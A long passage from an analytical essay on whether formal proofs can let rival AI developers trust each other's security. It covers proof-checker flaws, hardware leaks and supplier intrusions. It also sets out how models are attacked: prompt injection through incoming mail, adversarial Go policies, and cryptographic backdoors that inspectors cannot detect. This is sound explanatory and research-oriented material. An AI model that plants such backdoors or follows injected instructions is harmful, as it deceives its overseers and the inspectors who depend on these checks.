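Suppose one rival, A, wants to convince another, B, that no incoming message can crash a certain program. A could show B the results of ten years of testing, but B would have to believe that A had done the tests and reported every failure. Or A could give B the program, the theorem and the proof, and B could run the proof through its own checker. If the checker accepts it, B knows that the theorem follows from its stated assumptions, even if A is dishonest and an AI system loyal to A wrote every line.

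B still has to read the theorem and the model of the machine, since A might have proved something slightly weaker than it appears. In the list example, A could slip in a condition that the list has fewer than a thousand items. But these are much shorter than the proof. The 6.5 million lines about Signal rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, so B can leave 250 lines to the checker for every line it has to understand. The rivals could reduce the work further by agreeing on the theorem in advance. Anthropic did something similar for Fermat's Last Theorem, using a program to confirm that the statement Claude had proved matched the one in Lean's main public library.

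Unlike a search that found no bugs, a proof doesn't go out of date when a better model appears. No later model will find an input under 64 MB that crashes one of the 239 verified programs, as long as the proofs' assumptions hold and nobody changes the code.

Giving B a proof can help it attack A, because B generally needs A's program to check the proof and can then study the program for kinds of flaws the theorem doesn't cover. If A supplies proofs for only nine of its ten components, B also learns to look for flaws in the tenth first. Both risks are smaller if the rivals use the same public components. For example, seL4 is open source, so two rivals that both ran it could rely on the same proofs and would reveal little by saying that they use it.

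Proofs could also help rivals of unequal strength. Suppose the stronger rival gives the weaker one a proof about the weaker one's software instead of a list of its flaws. The weaker rival can check the proof with modest equipment, and no flaw of the kind the theorem covers can remain for the stronger one to exploit. The stronger rival doesn't have to hand over its best model, but the weaker one has to hand over its code.

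Faster verification also changes the dangerous period in which one rival has verified its software and the other has not. When verifying a kernel took 20 person-years, a rival could see the change coming long in advance. If it takes a month, the period may be too short for a preventive attack, and two rivals with similar AI models could verify their software at about the same time. But if only one rival has an AI model that can write such proofs, that rival could become much harder to attack in a matter of weeks, and in Powell's model sudden shifts of that kind are the most likely to lead to war.

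## How much of the security problem proofs can cover

A rival that accepts a proof also has to accept everything the proof assumes, which computer scientists call its trusted base. For the Signal proof, this includes the specifications, the processor model, the program that checks the proof, the chip everything runs on, and any unproved software that the proved part relies on. Most proofs don't cover employees and suppliers, but an attacker can get in through them just as well. All of these layers have failed at some point.

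### What nobody thought to forbid

A valid proof about the right program can still leave out something the owner cares about. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from IronFleet, a verified system that keeps copies of the same data on several servers. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, and clients resend messages they think have been lost, so IronFleet's servers recognised and ignored repeats. Otherwise a request to add 100 to an account might add 200. The researchers switched this feature off by changing seven lines of the program, and the changed program still passed verification because the specification had never required the servers to ignore repeats.

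IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission, and that the property they had proved, as they understood it, did not include ignoring repeats. That is reasonable, but such gaps are still hard to find. The researchers were experts too, and they admit that this one was not obvious to them at first. A rival reading another rival's theorem would face the same difficulty with much more at stake.

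AI now writes many specifications, and it makes mistakes that are easy to miss. According to Tolmach and Klaus, one team asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned roughly the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across the leading models, specifications scored nearly 100% on correct syntax but only about 46% on matching the real program.

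A theorem can also be true only because its assumption can never hold. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of an AI tool that had to formalise the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The correct value is 5 × 9 = 45.) The tool declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the formal version of the statement was provable.

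A dishonest rival could do the same thing on purpose. It might prove that no message can crash its program if forty conditions hold, two of which contradict each other. The other rival could guard against this by asking for an example in which all forty hold. It could also put bugs into the program and see whether the proof fails. Fonseca and colleagues recommend this, and Google DeepMind in effect did it with old versions of Signal. Neither method will reveal a danger that nobody on either side has thought of.

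### The software around the proof

Fonseca and colleagues also examined two other verified systems, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs across all three. Eleven were in the thin layer of unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The researchers found none in the proved protocols in more than eight months of searching. Unverified systems of the same kind have many protocol bugs, even after years of use.

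An attacker could have exploited one of the bugs in Verdi. Verdi's messages used spaces and line breaks to separate commands, and nothing stopped a client from putting line breaks inside its data. A client could therefore send one command that the server would read as several. The proof about how the servers handle commands was still correct, but the servers could receive commands that no client had properly issued. In another case, a server had to collect everything that a lagging server had missed. If the lagging server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the program ran out of a certain kind of memory and crashed. The code that crashed came from the proved part, but the proof did not account for how much memory the code would use.

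*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a more recent test that showed the same pattern. Ten AI agents had written and verified lean-zip, a program for compressing files. A Claude agent then attacked the program after its proofs and documentation had been removed to hide that the code was verified. In about 19 hours, the agent ran the program on more than 105 million generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

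It did find two flaws elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that reads the labels inside a ZIP archive had no proofs, and it used the size given in a label without checking it. A 156-byte file with a label giving a size of several exabytes made the program request more memory than the machine had, and crash. The other flaw was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the program could then write a huge amount of data into a 23-byte space. This flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

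One of lean-zip's main theorems is also weaker than it looks. It shows that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original, but a program that left the data unchanged at both steps would satisfy that too. The theorem doesn't cover files that the compressor never produced, which are what an attacker would send, although lean-zip has other proofs about how it decompresses.

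These results are more encouraging than the studies' titles suggest. Proof worked where people had applied it, and the flaws were concentrated in a small area. In the systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the connecting code and specifications were a few hundred lines, and a testing kit they built for those parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs. But an attacker can read the same studies and will start with the connecting code.

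### The program that checks the proof

A proof checker is also a program, and a flaw in it could let someone "prove" anything. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two such flaws within a week, both in its kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Each flaw allowed a malicious program to make the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that is false by definition. Every statement follows from False, so anyone who could prove it could also "prove" that their software was secure.

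Lean (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, helped by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, with discovering the earlier flaw. The flaw did little harm because the malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to subvert the proof check. Lean's developers advise anyone who distrusts a proof's author to use a separate tool called comparator, which the flaw did not affect.

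The later flaw affected comparator too. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the developers' account of its discovery. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers, which worked only because of the flaw. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour. The independent checker nanoda did not have this flaw, but Lean (2026) explains that it had recently had a different one, and that Kumar showed a single proof could exploit both.

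Using two checkers is less safe than multiplying their individual risks would suggest. If each had an independent 1% chance of containing a flaw that the attacker knew about, the chance that both did would be 1 in 10,000. But an attacker can keep searching until it finds a flaw in each. A rival might do better to write its own checker and keep it private, because nobody could then test a false proof against it in advance. The rival should also recheck old proofs whenever somebody repairs a checker, since a proof that depended on the flaw will no longer pass.

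Lean also allows a shortcut in which a proof relies on the result of running compiled code. This is faster, but it requires trusting the compiler too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security firm Trail of Bits describes a function that extracts a piece of a text. For a piece at an extremely distant position, the function's definition in Lean's logic gave an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole text. The researchers could therefore prove that an empty text was the same as a non-empty one, and they used that contradiction to derive Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can list the extra assumptions a proof uses, so a careful reader would have noticed that this proof relied on compiled code.

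None of these flaws makes an honest proof wrong. They matter to rivals because a rival may be dishonest, and because with AI it takes much less work to search a checker for flaws. They are also much easier to notice and fix than a bad specification, since a false proof of a famous conjecture attracts attention at once and the repair can take an hour.

### Leaks through the hardware

The corrected list program from the previous section returns item i only if i < n. Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, targets programs much like this one. A modern processor predicts what a program will do next so that it doesn't sit idle. Suppose the check i < n has nearly always succeeded. While the processor waits for the value of n, it will predict that the check will succeed again and start reading item i, even if "item i" is really part of a password stored after the end of the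 list.

Suppose the program then uses the item to choose one of 256 places in a table. The processor copies that place from main memory into its cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. When the processor finds that the check failed, it discards its results, but the copy stays in the cache. An attacker can then time a read of each of the 256 places. The copied place will read much faster than the others, and its position reveals one byte of the password.

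The proof about the list program is still correct. The program never returns anything from outside the list, and in the mathematical model it never reads anything from outside the list either, because the model does not include guesses or a cache.

Timing can also give secrets away even when the processor does no guessing. A program might compare a password with the correct one letter by letter and stop at the first difference. It is easy to prove that such a program always gives the right answer. But it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with the correct first letter, so an attacker can find the letters one at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 208 guesses (26 × 8) instead of about 209 billion.

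Cryptographers can prove that a program avoids this leak by showing that neither the order of its instructions nor the memory addresses it uses depend on the secret. The proof still relies on assumptions about the chip, for instance that it multiplies all numbers equally fast. Researchers have started to write models of what processors leak, but chip makers keep most of their designs secret, so outsiders can only test such a model against the real chip, much as Andrews and Zhang tested their copies of Python functions. Even seL4's proofs of confidentiality do not cover timing.

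These attacks work best when the attacker can run its own code on the victim's machine, as customers of a shared cloud service can. A rival that doesn't share its hardware is much less exposed, though attackers can measure some timing leaks over a network.

### Employees and suppliers

In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems, under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic is better placed than almost any other company to verify its own software, but Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents entered through sales, personnel and IT software that Anthropic gets from other companies. The agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

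Cathedral put the time at under 12 hours. But according to Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic*, Anthropic says Cathedral's researchers had already spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. They succeeded once they turned to the suppliers. If Anthropic had proved all its own software secure, the researchers would probably have turned to the suppliers sooner.

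Anthropic disputes how serious the intrusion was. The agents did not reach customers' conversations, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic says its monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings mean for national security. The barrier between the business systems and the models seems to have held. Still, a hostile intruder could learn a lot from staff messages, such as who has access to the models and how those people talk to each other.

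Suppliers could in principle verify their products, but the customer would then have to make sure it had connected and configured every supplier's products as the proofs assumed. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, told reporters that the risk from third-party applications was already an enormous problem for everyone.

Proving a program correct does not stop attackers from deceiving employees. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report by the Google-owned firm Mandiant on the break-ins it investigates, describes a group that calls company help desks, pretends to be an employee and asks for a new password. When the group then logs in, the proof would still hold, because the login program's specification requires it to admit anyone who has a valid password.

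### What logic rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. People who think mathematics makes verified security impossible usually have this theorem in mind.

No checker can always tell whether a program would ever send out a certain secret key. If one could, it would also reveal whether any given program P that never touches the key finishes running. Adding a line to the end of P that sends the key creates a new program that sends it exactly when P finishes, so checking the new program would settle the question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell whether a program finishes, for all programs.

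But the theorem is about all programs, and nobody needs to verify all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program, such as the list program, any more than the lack of a general method for proving theorems prevents mathematicians from proving one. It also permits a checker that sometimes gives no answer. The part of Linux that checks small programs before running them works this way, since it refuses any program it cannot follow, including some that are harmless. (It had flaws of its own, as Anthropic's search in December found, but they were ordinary bugs.)

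Rice's theorem rules out a general method for checking whether any given program behaves securely. Programmers can work around this by writing software with a proof in mind and avoiding constructions that are hard to reason about. The theorem is a bigger obstacle for a rival that has to judge a hostile author's program, which may have been made as confusing as possible. The rival's best response is to refuse to rely on any program that comes without a proof, which leaves the author with the difficult work of producing one.

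A different limit comes from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it is capable of basic arithmetic and has rules that a computer could check. So if Lean's logic is consistent, nobody can use it to prove that it will never yield a proof of False. Such a proof would give no reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove everything, including that it is consistent.

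The usual remedy is to prove a system sound inside a stronger one, and to assume that the stronger one is consistent. Candle, a 2022 version of the proof assistant HOL Light, has such a proof, which extends down to the machine code. The proof relies on an assumption from set theory that few mathematicians doubt.

That leaves a small doubt that no proof can remove. But mathematicians have used the standard axioms of set theory for about a century without finding a contradiction, and the flaws in Lean last July were programming errors that did not affect its underlying logic. A contradiction in the logic would be extraordinary, but specifications often omit something important, so a rival should worry mainly about the specification.

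### How many break-ins proofs could prevent

How much proofs could achieve in practice depends on how attackers get in. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), 31% of breaches began with a software flaw, which put flaws ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in the 19 years of the company's annual study. A supplier or other outside company was involved in 48% of breaches. Mandiant similarly found that attackers used a software flaw to get in in 32% of the investigations where it could identify the entry point. Mandiant's figures for break-ins to cloud services, reported by SecurityWeek, are very different.

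| How the attacker first got in (2025) | All investigations | Cloud break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 32% | 6% |
| Deception by phone | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen passwords and other credentials | 9% | 16% |
| Deception by email | 6% | 15% |
| Insiders | 6% | 14% |
| Another company's systems | 5% | 17% |
| Everything else | 31% | 9% |

Deception and stolen credentials together account for 26% of all the investigations and 54% of the cloud break-ins, counting only the first step of each attack. Passwork, which sells password software, notes that attackers misused credentials at some point in 39% of the breaches in Verizon's data.

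The easiest proofs to produce today cover crashes and memory errors. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors, and in 2020 Google Chrome's developers gave about the same figure for serious bugs. If that share applied to Mandiant's cases, proofs of memory safety for all software would have blocked the initial entry in about 22% of them (0.7 × 32%).

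This figure is probably too high, because browsers and operating systems are written largely in languages that make memory errors easy. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers use most in 2025 were in business software that runs on web servers. The SAP flaw was a failure to check what a user was allowed to do, and the Oracle flaw was a failure to check who the user was, so neither was a memory error. If memory errors made up only 30% of the flaws attackers used, the 22% would fall to about 10%. Proofs that every program also checks its users correctly could raise the figure to roughly 32%, or a little more if some of the supplier cases also began with a flaw. For cloud break-ins, the corresponding limit is about 6%.

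Some of the protection that proofs offer is available without elaborate proofs. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in about five years, mainly because its programmers wrote new code in languages that prevent such errors. But better software protects only those who install it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that about 13,000 organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of those that attackers were known to be using.

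Proofs would probably prevent fewer than a third of attacks on a rival AI system, because a determined attacker that cannot exploit the software will try another way in, such as deceiving the help desk. But the figures cover only how attackers got in, and proofs can also limit what an intruder does next.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose an attacker can try a software flaw, which works with chance 0.6, an employee, with chance 0.3, and a supplier, with chance 0.2. If these are independent, the chance that at least one works is

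1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.78.

Perfect proofs for all the rival's own software would remove the first way in and leave the chance of a successful attack at 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.44. If the rival instead proved only the barriers inside its system, so that an intruder of any kind reached the critical machines one time in ten, the chance would be 1 − 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.11. Doing both would reduce it to about 0.05.

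| What the rival proves | Chance of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% |
| All its own outer software | 44% |
| Only the inner barriers | 11% |
| Both | 5% |

On these numbers, proving the barriers is worth much more than proving everything outside them, and it takes far less work. The red team that could not get out of its compartment in Boeing's helicopter was in the position of such an intruder. Each of the three kinds of proof would bring the attack below the stability threshold of 0.6 in the ordinary case, but none would bring it near the 0.01 that a very large prize requires. An autonomous AI system might do better because it has no help desk to deceive, though an attacker may be able to deceive the AI itself.

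### Whether proof is the last patch

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the American formal verification company Galois, makes the optimists' case. It notes that Mozilla used AI to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in a single month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this frightening because attackers can use the same models and need only one good bug. It argues that defenders will lose if security depends on who has the better model for finding bugs, whereas proving a system correct would be "the last patch you need". Galois would begin with critical components such as memory isolation, access control and cryptography.

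Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is also optimistic about the technology but doubts what people conclude from it. Anyone can check a bug report by running the program and seeing whether it fails. A claim of verification is much harder to check, because somebody has to judge the definitions, the machine model and the prover, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the claim.

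Keles adds that readers used to have indirect reasons to trust such claims. The people who verified seL4 and CompCert spent years on the work and staked their reputations on it, other experts reviewed it, and later researchers built on it. Even so, those systems had bugs. AI has multiplied the amount of verified software, by Keles's rough guess a thousandfold, and nobody can review all of it that way. Keles would therefore like people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". For some software, such as user interfaces, Keles thinks there is no single notion of correctness to prove.

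The two sides agree about more than their titles suggest. Both favour proofs about components with a clear job, and few components have a clearer job than a barrier between two compartments. Keles's doubts are a reason to question the phrase "the last patch", since so many failures have come from specifications and connecting code. These doubts are especially serious between rivals, who cannot rely on each other's reputations.

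But rivals can get around the problem of volume by agreeing on a few definitions and one processor model, and using them for many proofs. Their best people and AI models can then spend years checking these for mistakes. Rivals can also isolate software that nobody knows how to specify. A rival doesn't need to know that the other's user interface is correct, as long as it has good evidence that a failure there won't spread to the rest of the system.

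Premise 4, that proof can supply the confidence rivals need, is therefore plausible for barriers and other small components but false for a whole organisation with its staff and suppliers. In the table below, "provable now" means that somebody has produced such a proof for a real system or could with existing tools.

| Layer | Provable now | Provable in principle | Not a mathematical question |
|---|---|---|---|
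| Specification | That its conditions don't contradict each other, and that it rules out certain known attacks | That the specifications of all the parts fit together | Whether it forbids everything the owner would want forbidden |
| Surrounding software | Small kernels, libraries and cryptographic code | Whole operating systems, network code and business software | Which old or unproved machines somebody has left connected |
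| Proof checker | That a small checker follows the rules of its logic, given a stronger assumption | The same for large proof assistants such as Lean, including their compilers | Whether to accept the axioms |
| Hardware | That parts of a chip's design are correct, and that a program's instructions and memory addresses don't depend on secrets | That a whole processor design leaks nothing through timing | Whether the factory built the chip as designed |
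| People and suppliers | That a stolen password opens only what its owner was allowed to open | That every supplier's product meets an agreed specification | Whether someone can deceive, bribe or threaten an employee |

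## Whether AI models themselves can be proved secure

Even if a rival had proved every program on its computers correct, an attacker could still try to mislead the AI model that those programs run. Training adjusts a model's weights, often billions of them, until its answers are good enough. The program that runs the model mostly multiplies and adds. Formal verification can show that it does this arithmetic correctly and that no intruder can change its memory. But the weights determine whether the answers are sensible, and no programmer wrote them, nor do they have a specification.

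### Attacks through ordinary messages

An adversarial input is designed to make a model make a mistake. The best-known examples are pictures with changes that are too faint for a person to notice but cause a model to mistake one object for another. Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. They receive their owner's instructions and other people's text in the same form, so a model may follow an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document it reads.

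These attacks exploit vulnerabilities, since they make a system do what its owner did not permit, but there may be no faulty code to repair. Suppose a rival's model reads incoming mail and makes payments, and a letter tricks it into paying the wrong party. Every proof about the computer still holds, because the mail program delivered the letter correctly and the payment program correctly checked that the model was allowed to pay.

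Rivals can't avoid this by ignoring each other, because under an agreement they exchange proposals, complaints and inspection reports. Each therefore has a legitimate way to send text to the other's model.

### Proofs that small changes don't matter

Certified robustness is a proof that no change to an input within a stated distance alters the model's output. One way to get such a proof is bound propagation, which works out the range of values that each part of the network could take. Consider a single neuron that receives two numbers, a and b, and computes

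z = 2a − b − 1.

Suppose an artificial neuron takes two inputs, a and b, and computes z = 2a − b − 1. It outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the output is 0.5. If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.1, a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6, so z lies between 0.2 (1.8 − 0.6 − 1) and 0.8 (2.2 − 0.4 − 1). If a positive output means "harmless", no permitted change can alter the verdict. If the attacker can move each input by up to 0.2, z can fall to −0.1, and the proof fails because the output is no longer always positive.

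In a larger network, the ranges from one layer become the inputs to the next. They tend to become wider than the true ranges, because the method doesn't track how values are related. If two neurons always output the same number, between 0.9 and 1.1, their difference is always zero, but simple bound propagation only shows that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. After many layers, the ranges may be too wide to prove anything, even about a robust network. Better tools track some of these relations and split hard problems into cases, which takes much more computing.

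Randomised smoothing avoids looking inside the network. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, asks the model about every copy and takes the most common answer. If an attacker shifts the input slightly, the noisy copies of the old and new inputs still largely overlap, so an answer that won by a wide margin must win again. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the answer cannot change within a distance of

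R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the size of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer (above one half), and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ at 0.5, a share of 84% gives a distance of 0.5 and a share of 98% gives about 1. Nobody can try every possible noise, so p is an estimate from a sample, and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

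These distances are tiny. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 brightness values, so if an attacker spreads a change of 0.5 evenly over them, each moves by about a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Bound propagation and related methods have reached networks the size of VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights that was included in the 2025 benchmarks of the annual competition for these tools. Smoothing works at larger sizes. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini et al., 2022) used two networks with about 860 million weights in total, and classified 71% of test photographs correctly with a certified distance of 0.5. Leading language models are far larger, and as far as is publicly known, nobody had certified one in this way by late 2026.

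For language, a bigger obstacle than size is defining which changes to the input should leave the answer the same. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after every pixel has changed slightly, so the right answer stays the same within a short distance. But adding "not" to a treaty can reverse its meaning, while rewording the whole text may preserve it. One can certify a model against a list of permitted substitutions, such as synonyms, but an attacker who wants to persuade the model will write something new. A good argument should sometimes change the model's answer, so a proof that nothing changes it would prove the wrong property.

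### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The board game Go is a good test of whether a sufficiently capable model is hard to fool even without a proof, because programs play it far better than people do and success is clearly defined.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It played badly enough to lose to human amateurs, but it could get KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then fail to save the group from capture. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo had more time and searched ten million positions per move.

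KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues point out that an idealised form of this training provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the theorem does not cover the training that is feasible in practice. According to the website *Adversarial policies in Go*, the ring attack also works against other superhuman programs, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

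Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was training KataGo on ring-shaped positions, which its developers had already begun to do. The resulting networks never lost to the original attacker. The second was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to counter them. The third was a Go program built on a different kind of neural network, the transformer. New attackers beat all three. The table gives some of the results, including one from *Beyond the Board*, by FAR.AI, the research group behind the work. The same attacker played both sets of games against the December 2023 network, and each of the other rows has a different attacker.

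| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network, searching more | 65,536 | 27% |
| Further practice (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same network, searching more | 65,536 | 42% |

The defences made attacks harder, but the attacker that won 81% of its games still needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which people easily learn to counter. In a different kind of attack, KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and the rules then forbade it to take one back.

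KataGo has improved since then. Its training site announced a very strong new network in April 2026, but the site rates networks by having them play each other, which would not reveal a weakness that seldom comes up in ordinary play. In July the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, so that game provides little evidence about whether the ring attack still works. Whether the newest networks would withstand a newly trained attacker seems to be an open question.

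The results against KataGo are discouraging because an attacker in Go has only a few hundred legal moves at a time, whereas a rival's model has to handle any text. But the attackers could run KataGo's network as often as they liked while they trained. A rival can make such training much harder by keeping its model private and limiting how often outsiders can query it, though an attack that works on one model may also work on a similar one.

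### Backdoors that an inspector may miss

A weakness in a model can also be deliberate, such as a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off. A rival might release a free model with a backdoor and wait for others to build on it. Or it might invite inspectors to examine its own model, which looks peaceful but will attack when it receives a certain message.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two theorems about whether inspectors could find such a backdoor. One concerns inspectors who can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. The dishonest trainer makes the model check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. If part of an input is a valid signature for the rest, the model gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it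 behaves as before. An inspector would have to forge a signature to notice any difference.

This backdoor works for any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. An inspector who can read the weights might spot the signature check but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

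The other theorem is about inspectors who see everything, including the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the agreed data and training method, and tampers only with the random numbers the method starts from. The replacements look random but contain a secret pattern, and adding that pattern to almost any input reverses the model's answer. Detecting the pattern would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is infeasible. New encryption standards rely on similar problems.

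This second result covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the result also requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, which the weights of an ordinary trained model are not. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the lattice-based version at least as well as the backdoor does.

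Their own backdoor works in deep networks if the first layer is random and fixed and the later layers meet certain conditions. It lets the trainer make two very different inputs look almost identical to the model, which could hide a dangerous object from a scanner. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly detect the backdoor. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the statistical distance between honest and dishonest models is about √(m/n), ignoring some smaller factors. With n at 10,000 and m at 100, this distance is 0.1, so an inspector judging whether a model was honest would be right at most about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

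None of this proves that anyone can hide a perfect backdoor in a leading language model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a way to build a backdoor into a language model so that no efficient inspector can find its trigger, but the method does not fully conceal that the backdoor exists. Another method conceals both the trigger and the backdoor's existence, but it relies on a form of code scrambling that is still impractical.

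An attacker who can only corrupt a model's training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who only supplies examples labelled according to a secret rule. The backdoor works only if training can teach the model that rule, in which case an inspector with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction. However, a rival inspecting the model would need examples of the trigger, which a hostile trainer has no reason to provide.

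Goldwasser and colleagues also see a serious obstacle to certified robustness. Suppose an honest trainer produces a perfectly robust model, and a dishonest one produces a backdoored copy that no quick test can distinguish from it. A quick test that always certified the honest model but never the copy would distinguish them, so no such test can exist. But a valid certificate for a particular input still rules out any backdoor triggered by a small change to that input. The theorem limits how often an inspector can obtain certificates without the trainer's help, but gives no reason to distrust the ones the inspector does obtain.

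The rivals could therefore ask the trainer to prove how it trained the model, with random numbers that they generate together. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss such schemes, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the proof doesn't show that the agreed data and design were harmless. A suspicious rival also can't count on removing a backdoor by training the model a little more, because any network can be rewritten so that the usual kind of further training leaves it unchanged.

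In a few cases one can remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from a program that adds numbers but sometimes gives wrong answers. Suppose the program works modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, and a rival has corrupted its answer to 2 + 3. The user picks a random number, say 4, and asks for 2 + 4, which is 6, and 3 − 4, which is 9. Adding 6 and 9 gives 5, the right answer, without asking the program for 2 + 3. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the majority answer. The method relies on the simple structure of addition. The paper extends it to some other tasks with simple structure, but nobody knows how to break a diplomatic message into random pieces like this.

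### The case for provably safe AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes avoiding these problems by not relying on neural networks for anything dangerous. It calls proof "the only path to controllable AGI", arguing that even a superintelligence cannot do what is provably impossible. Under the proposal, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would then rewrite those as ordinary programs with proofs of safety. Special hardware would run only programs that come with such proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the finished programs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of neural networks look too messy to verify.

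If this worked, much of the trouble with adversarial inputs and backdoors would disappear. But nobody has turned a leading language model into readable code that does the same job, and a rival that gave up neural networks before this was possible might fall far behind. The specifications are also harder to write than the proposal suggests. Tegmark and Omohundro think it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but attackers who talk a help desk into issuing a new password have valid credentials.

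Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a more flexible version with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier uses the world model to check that the AI meets the specification. The guarantee may be probabilistic, and people can start with rough world models and improve them.

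Critics mostly object to the world model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, and that the threats people worry about most are too complicated to model and measure precisely. One of Tegmark and Omohundro's examples is a biochemical design system that makes only what is provably safe for humans. Proving safety would require a reliable model of what any molecule might do in any human body. Predicting what a person or another AI will do after reading a sentence seems at least as hard.

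Supporters can reply that many useful proofs need only a cautious model of the environment. For example, one could prove that a drone's software keeps it inside a fence as long as the wind stays below 60 kilometres an hour and its position readings are accurate to two metres. Sensors can measure the wind, and the drone can land if it gets too strong. This is a good reply for fences and power limits, but it doesn't help with a claim such as "this model will keep the peace", because nobody can list the conditions under which that would be true.

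### A proved barrier around an unproved model

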